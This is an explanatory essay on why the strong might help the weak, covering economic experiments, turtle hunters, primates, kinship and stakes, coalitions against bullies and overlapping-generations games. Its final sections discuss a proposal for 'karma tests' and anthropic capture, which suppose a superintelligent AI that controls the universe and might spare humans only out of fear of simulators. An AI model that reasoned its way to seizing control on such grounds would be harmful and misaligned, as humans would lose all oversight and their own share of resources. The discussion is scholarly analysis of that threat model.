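In the first game, the people receiving help were equal partners who also gave something. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tested a case closer to Ben's. They recruited 2,253 people online. One player divided 50 cents with a receiver who had no say, either equally or by keeping 45 cents. A potential helper had 50 cents of her own and could give up to 45 cents to a receiver who had got only 5. The receivers came from an earlier study and took no further part, so they could not repay her, punish her or go elsewhere.

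A bystander then played a trust game with one of two potential helpers. The bystander could send the helper up to 30 cents, which the experimenters tripled, and the helper decided how much to return. In some versions, the bystander knew how much each potential helper had given and chose which one to play with.

Bystanders preferred people who had given more to the receiver and entrusted more money to them. This trust was justified, because those people also returned a larger share to the bystander. Helping someone powerless therefore reliably indicated how a person would treat a partner. In other versions of the experiment, people could spend money to fine the unfair player instead of helping the receiver. Bystanders also preferred those who fined the most, but less strongly than they preferred the biggest helpers.

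People gave more when they knew the bystander would find out, as the theory predicts. But the chance of being chosen had no clear effect beyond that, unlike in Barclay and Willer's experiment. Only about half of the potential helpers answered every comprehension question correctly, so some may have missed the difference between the versions. Or people may care about looking good to a future partner even when they have no competitor. Either way, the result is stronger evidence that kindness attracts partners than that competition makes people kinder.

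### Meriam turtle hunters

*Turtle hunting and tombstone opening* (Smith and Bliege Bird, 2000) describes a form of public generosity on Mer, an island of about 430 people in Australia's Torres Strait. When a Meriam family holds a feast to unveil a relative's tombstone, hunters supply sea turtles. For much of the year, they must travel 16 to 20 kilometres out to sea by boat, chase the turtles and jump into the water after them. The hunters pay for their own fuel, around 60 Australian dollars per boat, and hand over the whole catch. A turtle yields about 50 kilograms of meat, but the hunters get only an ordinary serving if they go to the feast.

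The hunt fits the signalling theory in several respects. It takes strength and skill, and only 15 of the 97 men aged 16 to 50 went on these long-distance hunts during a year of observation. Many people also learn who caught the turtles. Gintis and colleagues report that 54 feasts drew an average of about 175 people each, and gossip there spreads the news. When Smith and Bliege Bird asked 18 men to name good hunters, three individuals received 38% of the nominations.

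It is less clear what the hunters gain. People named them as valuable allies no more often than other men. None of the 13 women interviewed gave hunting ability as a criterion for choosing a mate, and 12 said that the ideal husband was hardworking or kind. Older men thought that a good hunting reputation impressed future parents-in-law. Preliminary figures showed that turtle hunters, especially hunt leaders, had more children than other men of the same age, but this might have been because they were healthier or stronger, not because their hunting impressed anyone.

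Anyone can attend the feasts, including men who have never hunted and are now too old to start. These men eat because the hunter can't decide who gets a share and because he benefits from a larger crowd. He isn't singling out the weak for help. Hunters' generosity also depends on the occasion. When turtles come ashore to nest, women, children and older men can collect them too, so providing one no longer proves skill. People then divide more than half of the turtles among only four or five households.

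### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues looked for competitive helping in chimpanzees. A proposer had eight grapes and could offer some of them to a responder, keeping the rest if the responder accepted. Some sessions had one proposer. In others, two proposers made offers and the responder could accept only one.

Competition didn't raise offers overall. By the ninth session, they averaged about 2.5 grapes with two proposers and 3 with one. But with two proposers, a chimpanzee had a 57% chance of offering more in the last trial of a session than in the first, compared with 37% with one. Chimpanzees with a competitor raised their next offer about half the time after a rejection and 29% of the time after an acceptance.

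A chimpanzee that gets nothing for a low offer may raise its next one without thinking about its competitor. To check this, the researchers looked at trials in which the second proposer could see the first offer. By the final session, chimpanzees that had just been rejected outbid first offers of up to four grapes more often than a random preference for small offers would predict. So some of them were probably competing, but for a responder that could refuse them. Offering grapes to that responder is very different from being kind to a third chimpanzee that has nothing to give.

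Partner choice can reward helping the weak only if choosers prefer those who do it. In *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) tested for this preference in one of our closest relatives. They showed 24 bonobos animations in which a shape struggled to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. The researchers then offered the bonobos pieces of apple under paper cut-outs of the two shapes, and the bonobos tended to reach for the piece under the hinderer. They also tended to favor the hinderer after watching human actors, one of whom tried to return a dropped toy while another snatched it away.

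Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos are attracted to dominant individuals, and in a further experiment the bonobos preferred a dominant character to a subordinate one. A dominant ally can be useful in a fight. If observers choose partners for their dominance, Ann may become more attractive by pushing Ben down the hill. Human infants usually prefer the helper, so the preference for helpers, which would protect Ben, may have evolved relatively recently in our lineage. However, cartoon shapes test partner choice only indirectly, and a bonobo's choice of apple may not predict its choice of companion.

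### Resentment of conspicuous helpers

Ann's kindness can also make other people look mean. In a group game that Raihani and Power describe, players contributed to a common pot and could vote to expel someone after each round. They expelled the most generous members as often as the worst free-riders. One voter explained, "He makes us all look bad."

Raihani and Power report that outsiders who watch such a game, and so are not competing with the helper, rarely punish generous players. In an experiment by Pleasant and Barclay, players punished generous members most when an observer was about to choose a partner from the group. So the competition that rewards Ann for being kind also gives her rivals a reason to punish her for it. If they succeed, she may do better to help Ben only as much as others do.

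Ann may also lose Carl's trust if she tells him that she helped Ben. Observers tend to think less of people who advertise their good deeds, because they suspect a selfish motive. Ann therefore needs Carl to find out without her seeming to have told him, which limits how much she can gain from help that nobody would otherwise notice.

### Choosing whom to exploit

Freedom to choose partners lets people avoid bullies, but it also lets bullies choose their victims. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) models both effects. Each round, every agent visits another agent of its choice, and the two compete over something valuable. Each can be aggressive or give way. If both give way, they share and get 0.6 each. If only one is aggressive, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the higher-ranked agent gets an extra reward that depends on how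 unequal the two ranks are in power. Agents learn from experience whom to visit and how to behave as host and as visitor.

When agents meet at random, a population of equals settles on a convention that avoids fights, such as the host giving way to the visitor. As power becomes more unequal, the highest-ranked agents become aggressive everywhere, and eventually the convention collapses. In a population of 20, the top half are then always aggressive and the bottom half always give way.

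When agents can choose whom to visit, they avoid the worst bullies, and most of the population keeps to the convention however unequal power is. But in the convention that survives, the visitor is aggressive and the host gives way. Foley and colleagues explain that it survives because every agent except the lowest-ranked can find someone weaker to be aggressive towards. Everyone visits the lowest-ranked agent, which can decline to visit a bully but cannot stop one from visiting.

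The lowest-ranked agent does better in the model than it would in many real cases. It still gets 0.4 from each aggressive visitor, and it can be aggressive itself when visiting, because hosts have learned to give way. A real victim might prefer to have no visitors at all. In another version, where rank depends on what agents have earned, popular hosts grow powerful and become aggressive. Others then avoid them and they lose their power, so nobody stays at the bottom for long. That would be some comfort to an agent whose weakness is temporary, but it would not help Ben, who can't gain power however often his rank changes.

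### When being chosen no longer matters

Ann's reason to help Ben disappears if nobody she wants as a partner is watching. It can also weaken once Carl has become her partner. She still has to help Ben if Carl would otherwise leave her, but she can stop if leaving has become difficult for him.

Observers may also stop paying attention when most candidates are good partners. In the model by Gintis and colleagues, watching for signals takes effort, and it benefits a chooser only if it helps him avoid a bad partner. Suppose a good partner is worth 3 to Carl and a bad one 1. If half the candidates are good, he gains an average of 1 by picking a helper instead of choosing at random. If 95% are good, he gains only 0.1 and may not bother to find out how Ann treats others.

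Even an attentive chooser may want something other than kindness. Raihani and Power describe research showing that people value mercy in others only when it suits their own goals, and rate merciless people more favourably when mercilessness would serve those goals. Someone who needs a business partner may be pleased that Ann looks after Ben, but someone who needs tenants evicted for falling behind on rent may prefer her rival.

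## When the helper has a stake in the weak party

Ann may also help Ben because she does better when he does. Suppose he lives next door, and burglars leave both houses alone as long as somebody is home in one of them. Ben is bedridden, so he is always home. If Ann's meals let him stay there instead of moving to a hospital, her house stays protected. He isn't repaying her, and she would benefit just as much if he disliked her and nobody knew about the meals.

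Biologists call this a stake, or fitness interdependence. If a share *s* of Ben's gain comes back to Ann without anyone deciding to repay her, she does better to help him when

*sb* > *c*

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, a stake of just over one third is enough. Ann doesn't need to expect future dealings with Ben or have anyone watching her, so neither δ nor *q* appears in the condition.

A lone helper with a large enough stake does better than the refusers around her, so selection favours helping even when helpers are rare. Unlike Sugden's able workmates, Ann also loses by leaving the weak party out.

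A helper's stake is specific to each relationship. As *Cooperating to show that you care* points out, people have different stakes in a spouse, a friend and a casual acquaintance, and two people may depend on each other unequally. Stakes also change as people learn skills, grow old or prepare to leave the group.

A stake can be negative. Suppose ten people live on a fixed supply of food, and anything extra for one of them comes equally out of the other nine's shares. Each then has a stake of −1/9 in each of the others. If Ann gives up 1 unit to get Ben 3 more, she also loses a third of a unit from her own share. She would gain by depriving him of 3 units if the effort used up less than a third of a unit.

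### Kinship and its spillover

William Hamilton's 1964 rule for when selection favours helping a relative has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of *s*. Helping a relative can favour the helper's genes because the relative may carry copies of them. Relatedness is 1/2 between parent and child or between full siblings, 1/4 between half-siblings and 1/8 between first cousins. With the usual numbers, a gene for helping full siblings can spread because half of 3 is more than 1, but a gene for helping half-siblings cannot because a quarter of 3 is less than 1. Each parent has a stake of 1/2 in a newborn, even though the newborn has almost no leverage over anyone.

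In Hamilton's rule, *b* and *c* measure reproduction, not comfort or years of life. Suppose Ben is Ann's brother and will never have children or help relatives raise theirs. Feeding him may save his life, but *b* is still zero, so the rule does not predict that selection will favour feeding him. The same goes for a grandfather with dementia. People who look after such relatives are probably acting on feelings that spread because they also led people to care for relatives who went on to have children.

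The psychologist Stephanie Preston similarly argues that the human urge to help strangers grew out of the mechanisms that make mammals look after their young. A mother rat will carry a stray pup back to her nest even if it belongs to another female. Preston expects the urge to be strongest when the victim, like an infant, is helpless, distressed, and in immediate need of something the observer knows how to give.

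Whether selection leaves such a response open to strangers depends on how often it misfires and how hard it is to make more precise. Suppose a mother comes across ten infants in trouble during her life, nine of them her own. Helping an infant lowers her fitness by 1 and raises the infant's by 20. If she has a stake of 1/2 in her own infants' fitness and none in the stranger's, she gains 9 each time she helps one of her own and loses 1 when she helps the stranger. Her total is 80 if she helps all ten, and it would be 81 if she could always recognise her own and helped only them.

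If a mother tries to help only her own infants but wrongly ignores them more than 1.2% of the time, she ends up with less than the 80 she would get by helping every infant, so selection would favour helping them all. If only three of the ten infants were hers, she could wrongly ignore her own a quarter of the time and still do better by being selective.

Care for strangers' infants is a by-product here, and it lasts only while those infants are rare or hard to tell from the helper's own. It would also help Ben less than it would help a lost child, because a grown man who needs the same help every day doesn't much resemble a baby in trouble.

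### Safety in numbers

Animals can also have a stake in companions who are not their relatives. In some species, adults put off breeding and help raise others' young. In *The evolution of cooperative breeding through group augmentation*, Kokko, Johnstone and Clutton-Brock accept that kinship explains much of this but model another reason. If animals survive or breed better in larger groups, a helper benefits from adding recruits to its group. In their model, this benefit can make helping evolutionarily stable even without kinship.

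Kingma (2014) distinguishes immediate benefits from delayed ones. Extra group members can immediately dilute the risk from predators, keep watch or help to defend the territory. Later, when the helper is breeding itself, the recruits it raised may help it in turn. Of these, Ben could only dilute a risk.

If a predator takes one group member at random, adding a sixth member to a group of five reduces each existing member's risk from 20% to 16.7%. Adding one member to a group of 50 reduces it only from 2% to 1.96%. The benefit to each existing member shrinks roughly with the square of the group's size, so a helper has far more reason to keep a weak member alive in a small group than in a large one.

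If the predator takes the slowest member instead, Ben's presence protects Ann even better. But she then has no stake in his being able to run, so she might feed him and leave his broken leg untreated.

The others also benefit from Ben's presence, whether or not they feed him. Suppose five people each have a stake of 0.1 in him, and an act of help takes 1 from the helper and gives him 3. Their stakes would return 1.5 in total but only 0.3 to the helper, so Ben could go hungry even though everyone in the group would rather he were fed.

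### The boxed pigs

Sometimes one party gains enough from a task to do it for everybody. Game theorists illustrate this with two pigs in a long pen that has a lever at one end and a food trough at the other. Pressing the lever delivers 10 units of food but takes effort worth 2, and a pig that presses gets to the trough late. *Dominated Strategies & Iterative Removal*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives these payoffs, with the large pig's first.

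| | **Small pig presses** | **Small pig waits** |
|---|---|---|
| **Large pig presses** | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| **Large pig waits** | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

If only the large pig presses, the small one eats 4 units before the large pig arrives and pushes it aside. The large pig eats the other 6, for a net gain of 4 after the effort of pressing. If only the small pig presses, it finds only 1 unit left.

The small pig does better by waiting, whatever the large pig does. The large pig would do best if the small one pressed, but since the small one won't, the large pig gets 4 by pressing and 0 by waiting. So it presses, and the small pig can eat without working because it is weak. If the small pig could compete with the large one at the trough, it too might have a reason to press.

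Baldwin and Meese tested real pigs in this situation in 1979. According to Jackson and colleagues, after ten tests large pigs pressed the lever 75 times per 15 minutes when alone and 105 times when with small pigs. Small pigs pressed 70 times when alone and 5 times when with large pigs. The pigs didn't need to reason about each other to reach this pattern, because a small pig that kept pressing and finding the trough almost empty would learn to stop.

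The large pig has no stake in the small one, though, and would lose nothing if the small one died. It presses to feed itself, and the small pig benefits only because the large pig can't be at both ends of the pen. If the lever were beside the trough, the large pig could press and eat all 10 units. If it could force the small pig to press, it would get 9 instead of 4. The arrangement is stable, but the small pig's share depends on the layout of the pen.

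The strong party has a stake in the weak one when it benefits from a by-product of the weak one's behavior. For example, if Ben deters burglars from Ann's house just by being at home, Ann has a reason to keep him there.

### Siding with a bully's victim

Ann could also protect Ben to hold back a rival. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), the biologist Sergey Gavrilets asks whether selection could make bystanders take a victim's side for this reason.

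Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?* quotes his simplest example. Three individuals, A, B and C, have one unit of food each, and each produces a third of the group's young. Then A takes B's unit. If reproduction is proportional to the square of the food an individual has, A's two units count for 4 and C's one unit counts for 1. A now produces 80% of the young and C produces 20%, even though C still has its unit of food.

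In the general version, an individual with *R* units of food produces a share of the young equal to *R*^β divided by the sum of everyone's *R*^β. The exponent β measures how strongly reproduction favours the rich. If β is 1, the theft doesn't affect C, who still produces a third of the young, but if β is 4, C's share falls to about 6%. Whenever β is above 1, passing food from a poorer member to a richer one reduces everyone else's share of the young. The loss is greater in small groups. If β is 2 and everyone starts with equal amounts of food, the theft cuts each bystander's reproduction by 40% in a group of three, 17% in a group of ten and 4% in a group of 50.

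This doesn't give C a reason to feed B or want it to do well. C would rather B had the food than A, but C's share would have risen to 50% if B's food had rotted, and to 80% if C had stolen it. B is also a rival, so C's stake in B is negative.

C's interest in stopping A may not be strong enough to make fighting worthwhile. Gavrilets simulated 200 groups whose members differed in strength. Each member found 50 units of food in its life, and another member challenged it for each unit. If only one was willing to fight, that one got the food, and if neither was, the finder kept it. If both fought, the stronger one usually won. The loser's injuries set it back by two to eight times the food's value, and the fight set the winner back too.

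Genes set how strong an individual had to be relative to its opponent before it would fight as a finder or as a challenger. When fighting is costly and no bystander can join in, the strong take food from the weak, who mostly give it up without a fight. Reproduction is then very unequal.

Gavrilets added one bystander to each conflict and another gene that controlled when the bystander joined the finder's side. The bystander never got any food by joining, and it could be injured. The pair's combined strength was their average strength multiplied by 2^α, where α (alpha) measures how much they gain by fighting together. If α is 1, their combined strength is the sum of their strengths. If α is 2, they fight like one individual with four times their average strength, and if α is 3, like one with eight times.

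Helping needed an α of at least 3, the highest of the three values that Gavrilets tried in these simulations. It evolved most readily in small groups with steep hierarchies whose members could judge one another's strength accurately. There was far less bullying, though some remained, and reproduction became much more equal. Gavrilets sums up the psychology that evolved as "help if helping is feasible". Helping of this kind requires no kinship, repayment, reputation or competition between groups.

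The condition on α is hard to meet. In the square law of combat, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out for armies with guns, α is only 2. The model also draws bullies, victims and bystanders from the same population. If one bully were a hundred times as strong as anybody else, no pair could stop it even with α = 3, so bystanders that help only when they are likely to win would not help its victims.

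The victim also has to be able to fight. The formula counts even a victim with no strength as half of a pair, so with α = 3 a bystander who joins such a victim fights with four times her own strength, although in reality she would be fighting alone. Ben would need at least two able defenders, but the model has only one bystander, which also means that it avoids free-riding among bystanders.

Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, predicted that coalitions against top-ranking males would form mainly among males of middle and low rank, usually between partners close in rank. An individual that can't help in a fight makes a poor ally for any of them.

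### How much help interdependence produces alone

Friends seem to have a more direct stake in each other. An animal that depends on its partner for food in bad times should want to keep that partner alive. In *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, Leimar and Bshary (2024) tested how much help evolves for this reason.

Leimar and Bshary simulated populations of at least 4,000 individuals living in groups, inspired by vampire bats. Each day some individuals fail to find food and can ask successful group members for a share. Every act of help strengthens the bond on both sides. Inherited traits control how fast bonds grow, how much an individual gives, and how sharply it cuts back when a partner has taken more than it has returned. The young join groups at random, so group members aren't close relatives. Leimar and Bshary suggest that such bonds may have begun between mothers and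 offspring, where help at first goes only one way.

In one simulation, a good deal of helping evolved when groups of 24 split into resting places with about four individuals in each. Individuals lived substantially longer than they would have without help, and those of low quality gained proportionally the most. High-quality individuals often gave more than they received, but the totals given and received within a pair were still strongly correlated, at 0.77. Helping almost disappeared when all 24 shared one resting place.

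The researchers then removed reciprocity by making individuals ignore how much a partner owed them. They did this in groups of two, where neither individual had another possible partner and each should have had the largest possible stake in the other, but very little helping evolved.

This is surprising because, at the amounts individuals typically gave when reciprocity was allowed, a little more help lowered the recipient's risk of death about eight times as much as it raised the donor's. A stake of just over one eighth would have been enough to justify the extra help. Part of the explanation may be that partners are easy to replace. The model replaces a dead individual within about 20 days, and an average survivor would need help about twice in that time. A partner is also worth keeping alive only if it will help later, and without reciprocity it loses nothing by accepting food and giving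 none back.

In the full model, Ben would do well at first, because individuals gave new group members close to the maximum. But his debt would grow with every meal, and each partner would give him less and less.

### Helping to show a stake

Ann may help Ben to show him that she has a stake in him, even when that stake is too small to justify the help on its own. *Cooperating to show that you care* takes its main example from the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Martu women hunt small animals from shared camps and divide the meat roughly equally among everyone present, including people who didn't hunt. The best hunters give away the largest part of their catch and get no extra meat in return. The women explain that sharing creates *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of a close-knit group. A woman can then leave her children in camp and rely on a friend to look after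 them.

In the paper's model, Ann first decides whether to help Ben. Ben then decides whether to trust her with something, and she either repays his trust or betrays it. Suppose they each get 1 if she repays it and 0 if he never trusts her. If she betrays him, she gets 2 and he loses 1. She would betray him if she had no stake in him, but with a stake above 1/2 she does better to repay his trust, because betraying him would gain her only 1 and leave him 2 worse off.

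Now suppose that helping Ben takes 2.5 from Ann and gives him 2. Her stake alone would never justify this, since even a stake of 1 would return only 2. But if Ben trusts only people who have helped him, anyone with a stake above 1/2 gains by helping, while anyone with a smaller stake would lose, even if they later betrayed him. Ben can therefore judge whom to trust by who has helped him.

People in this model help more than their stake alone would justify, but only if the recipient's trust is worth having. If Ben has nothing to entrust to Ann, she gains nothing by winning his trust, and the condition for helping is again *sb* > *c*. Sometimes he needs very little to entrust. For example, if a larger camp deters raiders better, the others benefit when someone who could leave trusts them enough to stay. As with other costly signals, however, the "help" needn't be of any use to Ben, and in some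 cases people signal even though they are slightly hostile to the recipient.

### How a stake disappears

If Ann buys a burglar alarm, she no longer needs Ben to be at home. Her stake in him is gone, even though he is still as ill and her meals help him as much as before. A partial substitute reduces her stake. Suppose her stake is 0.5, and a replacement could supply 80% of what she gets from Ben. Her stake then falls to 0.1, so she will give up 1 unit to help him only if he gains more than 10 units, rather than more than 2.

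A new neighbour can't replace a brother as a relative, but relatives can still compete with one another for help. When food is short, feeding one child leaves less for the others. The parent is equally related to all of them, so selection may favour feeding the child most likely to survive and reproduce, and the weakest may get nothing.

Bystanders can protect a victim from a bully only if they are strong enough together. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated 15 males, each with a dominance score that rose until the age of 25 and then declined. A coalition's score was the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a factor for how well they could organise through gossip. When that factor was low, the most dominant male ruled. From about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 sometimes took over, but it lost control whenever an exceptionally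 dominant male reached his prime. Above about 0.35, the coalition ruled permanently.

By the model's formula, a coalition of 15 has about 2.2 times the average member's score when the factor is 0.15, and 5.2 times when it is 0.35. Even if the factor were 1, the coalition could not match an individual with more than about 15 times the average. These males want to dominate and resent being dominated, but they have no concern for the weak. They admit a new member only if he raises the coalition's score, so they would not admit one whose score is zero. He may still benefit if they restrain bullies. But if one individual is stronger than all the others combined, they can't stop that individual from taking what the weak male has, even if they would all gain by stopping it.

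## When every agent may meet a stronger one

Even a male who can beat everyone else in his group combined will grow old, and some younger male will then be able to do to him whatever he did to the weak. If the dominant male will be treated as he treated others, he has a selfish reason to treat them well now, even though nobody can yet make him.

In a simple example of how this could work, Ben is old, Ann is in her prime and Dora is a child. Ben will be dead by the time Ann needs looking after, so he can't repay her. But Ann expects Dora to look after her only if she has looked after Ben herself, and Dora will expect the same of somebody who isn't born yet. This is a kind of indirect reciprocity in which help always goes from the younger person to the older one.

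### Supporting the old

The economist Peter Hammond's 1975 chapter "Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?" describes a model called the Pension Game. Each player in an endless line chooses once whether to help the player just before her, and her payoff depends on that choice and on what the next player does. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) tested the game on students.

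| | **Next player helps her** | **Next player refuses** |
|---|---|---|
| **She helps the player before** | 50 | 15 |
| **She refuses** | 70 | 30 |

Everybody refusing is an equilibrium, because each player gets 30 and would get 15 by helping alone. It is also an equilibrium for each player to help as long as all the earlier ones did, because each then gets 50 and anyone who refuses gets 30.

The second pattern depends on a threat that players would really carry out, and under tit-for-tat they wouldn't. Suppose Ann refused to help Ben, and each player is supposed to copy the one before. If Dora copies Ann and refuses to help her, the next player will refuse Dora, who will end up with 30. If Dora forgives Ann, she gets 50. Dora would forgive, and Ann knows it. Under an unforgiving rule, where one refusal ends all help for good, Dora gains nothing by forgiving, so the threat works. But a single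 lapse then leaves every later player without help.

Offerman and colleagues describe a subtler rule called "defector-detector". Players refuse to help anyone who wrongly refused others, but they still help someone who refused a wrongdoer. Dora can then refuse Ann, still get help herself, and finish with 70. The rule is much like Sugden's good standing, and again punishing leaves the punisher better off.

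The folk theorem also holds for such games. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, shows that players with finite lives can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, as long as they live long enough and their lives overlap for long enough. If punishing a cheat harms the punishers, they can collect their reward after the cheat has died. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, applies similar reasoning to organisations that outlive their members, and finds that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best.

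People don't find the cooperative equilibrium easily. Offerman and colleagues recruited 77 students at Tilburg University. After each choice there was a 90% chance that the line would continue, and the last player got 40 whatever she did. If everyone followed the unforgiving rule, players would earn an average of 49 by helping and 31 by refusing. Yet without advice, players helped in only 5 of 31 choices. When the instructions included an earlier participant's advice to follow that rule, they helped in 11 of 30.

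The students also wrote complete strategies, and even with the advice, 16 of 38 chose never to help. The researchers combined the strategies at random in a million simulated lines. With advice, the rate of helping started at 37% and soon fell to 7%, well below the 18% in lines without advice, because each refusal led the unforgiving players behind to refuse too. Replacing the unforgiving rule with defector-detector raised the average to 23%. Players who never helped still earned slightly more than those using defector-detector, 36.0 against 34.4, and their payoffs varied less.

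Experience may not solve the problem because, as Offerman and colleagues point out, someone who learns in old age whether her children will support her can no longer change how she treated her own parents. But communities could still learn from their neighbours. Where everyone helps, people get 50 each instead of 30, and other communities might notice and copy the custom. Selection between communities would then favour supporting the old, although a lone helper among refusers would lose by it.

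As with good standing, Dora has to know a lot about the past, since whether Ann was wrong to refuse Ben depends on what Ben did for the person before him, and so on back. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, finds that with even mild limits on this knowledge, players who follow definite plans cannot support the old in any equilibrium. Players can sustain support by leaving some of their choices to chance, but only if they are exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. After small random changes in what each player wants, nobody helps. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, reaches a similar result for certain classes of games in which newcomers see only recent history.

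The old man in this game qualifies for help because he once gave it. A man disabled from birth never supported his parents, so he would get help only if the players excused him. They do excuse the first player in the line, who gets 50 without having helped anyone. But, as with Sugden's workmates, the able players would do better under an equally stable rule that excluded the disabled man.

### A chain of civilisations

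The same reasoning might apply to civilisations. Suppose civilisation B discovers a weaker one, A, and can take whatever it wants. If B takes everything, it gets 3 and A gets 0. If B spares A, each gets 2. Later a stronger civilisation, C, discovers B, and then D, which is stronger still, discovers C. If each takes what it can, B gets 3 from meeting A and 0 from meeting C, for a total of 3. If each spares the weaker one, B gets 2 from each meeting, for a total of 4. Every civilisation does better when the weaker are spared except D, the strongest, which gets 2 instead of 3.

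Sparing A costs B 1, and C's restraint is worth 2 to B. If stronger civilisations spare only those that spared others, B gains by sparing A when its chance *p* of meeting such a civilisation is above one half. In general, the condition is

*p* > *c*/*b*

For this to work, a stronger civilisation must arrive, know what B did, and follow the rule. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, *p* is 51%, just enough. At 75% each, *p* is 42%, which is too low. If B also gives less weight to the distant future, it needs a higher *p*.

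If sparing A took only 0.001 from B, and C's restraint were still worth 2, it seems *p* would have to be only one in 2,000. However, C might be no more generous than B was. Suppose B owns a galaxy and leaves A a thousandth of it. If C then seizes the galaxy and leaves B a thousandth, B gets back only as much as it gave up, so sparing A would not be worthwhile even if B were certain about C. B would gain if C owned a thousand galaxies and gave B a thousandth of them, or if B cared far more about surviving at all than about keeping the last thousandth of its galaxy.

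Taking everything is also an equilibrium, because a civilisation that spares others when no one else does loses 1. Defenders of the argument expect agents to move to the better equilibrium in time, because nearly all of them gain. But if B is 90% sure of meeting a stronger civilisation that can read its record, at least 56% of such civilisations must already follow the rule before B gains by following it. Even with *b* = 3, the figure would be 37%. For two partners playing tit-for-tat with the same costs and benefits and δ = 0.9, the required share was one eighteenth. Tit-for-tat can start with so few cooperators because two who meet keep benefiting each round, whereas B benefits only once from sparing others.

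Civilisations also face Dora's problem. If C plunders B for having plundered A, D has to know why C did it, and a civilisation could hide its past by leaving no survivors.

If the strongest civilisation knows that nothing stronger exists, it gains nothing by sparing anyone. The one below it, if it can work this out, has no reason to be kind either, and so on down the chain. Similarly, repeating a game makes no difference when the last round is known, a result that *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the Chainstore Paradox.

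Uncertainty about rank can give even the strongest civilisation a reason to be kind. If ten civilisations will meet in order of strength and none knows its place in that order, each has a 90% chance, as far as it can tell, of meeting a stronger one. But a civilisation probably learns something about its rank as it grows, so the argument is weakest for the agents that could do the most harm. One that has explored a billion galaxies without meeting an equal should be less worried than one that has just left its home planet.

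It is also unclear who counts as weaker. A rule that protects every weaker civilisation might extend to dolphins, ants or bacteria, and sparing all of them would require the strong to give up much more than sparing one neighbour. If agents draw the line in different places, one that thinks it has followed the rule may appear to another to have broken it.

A narrower rule might serve the strong better. A is at the bottom of the chain above, so it has never had anyone to spare. Suppose the others agree to spare only civilisations that have themselves spared somebody, and to ignore what happens to A. B then gains 1 by plundering A and loses nothing. If the others still treat B's record as clean, the rest of the chain can carry on as before. This is the same objection that Eriksson makes to Vanderschraaf.

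Humans have power over other animals, and this may count against them. A stronger agent that treated humans as humans treat pigs would be following the rule, and under defector-detector it could keep a clean record for whoever came next. People who accept the argument usually take this as a reason to treat animals better. But if the stronger agent arrives before humans improve their treatment of animals, or judges them by their whole history, the rule gives it no reason to spare them.

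### Tests by an unseen observer

An agent that has never met anything stronger may still suspect that something stronger is watching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one version of this anthropic capture, in which an AI that can't rule out living in a simulation might behave as the simulators would want.

A 2025 forum post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, proposes giving powerful agents more reason to suspect that someone stronger exists. People would one day run simulated worlds in which some agent wrongly believes that it rules everything. In one example, the rulers are a cabal of old ladies who have mastered magic. If they show the weak a little mercy, the simulators bring them into the real world and give them control of far more resources. Otherwise they become ordinary citizens there, neither rewarded nor punished. Actors take the place of anyone the ladies decide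 to torture.

According to the post, even an AI with a proof that it has no rivals would have to allow some small chance that it was in a test, because simulators could edit its mind so that it found a false proof convincing. For example, the AI might think it had proved that building a friendly AI is so hard that no species like ours ever survives to run simulations, and therefore that nobody is testing it.

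The post says that even a small chance of a test is enough to make kindness worthwhile, because the AI would have to give up very little. It suggests the AI might give humans a billionth of the universe, which is ten trillion stars if 10²² are within reach. If passing the test were worth as much to the AI as everything it owns, it would gain by being kind as long as the chance of a test was above one in a billion. The post imagines a far larger reward, so the required chance would be even smaller.

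However, an AI that takes such small chances seriously must also consider tests with the opposite marking scheme. Some simulators might reward it for pursuing its goals ruthlessly, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. If *p*₊ is the chance of a test that rewards kindness and *p*₋ the chance of one that rewards unkindness, the condition becomes

(*p*₊ − *p*₋)*b* > *c*

If the two chances are equal, they cancel, however large the reward is.

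There is some reason to think that tests rewarding kindness are more likely than tests rewarding ruthlessness. According to the post, any group that fears losing a conflict completely has a motive to run tests of kindness, because they might make the winning side more merciful. It is harder to see who would benefit from spreading the idea that ruthlessness pays. However, an agent that wanted obedience might reward it, and obedience need not include kindness to anyone else.

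A different difficulty is how the AI would know what its simulators want. David Matolcsi, who has proposed a related scheme, points out in the comments on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* that they might be crystal people who care about rocks. The post's author replies that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, since there is plenty of room for humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi answers that there isn't enough room if "agent" and "existing" can mean almost anything, and that an AI that doubts logic itself can't assume these words have their usual meanings. He thinks such deals may be worth trying eventually but have a decent chance of not working at all.

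Another commenter doubts that an AI could learn much from human plans to run these tests. People would run them to influence a superintelligence, but a civilisation that had already learned to build safe AI would have no need to. Humans would also have a reason not to follow through. By the time they are powerful enough to run the tests, any AI they hoped to influence has already made its choice, so skipping the tests would save resources. The post answers that people value divine justice for its own sake. That may be true, but the scheme would then rely on the kindness of the strong, which it was supposed to replace.

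### The weak who have nothing to trade

*Karma Tests* replies to an argument that sound decision theory gives the powerful no reason to be generous to anyone who has nothing to offer them. The theories in question do recommend cooperating in some surprising cases. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the open one. These theories tell the player to take only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if the predictor fills the box without regard to what the player will do, they tell the player to take both.

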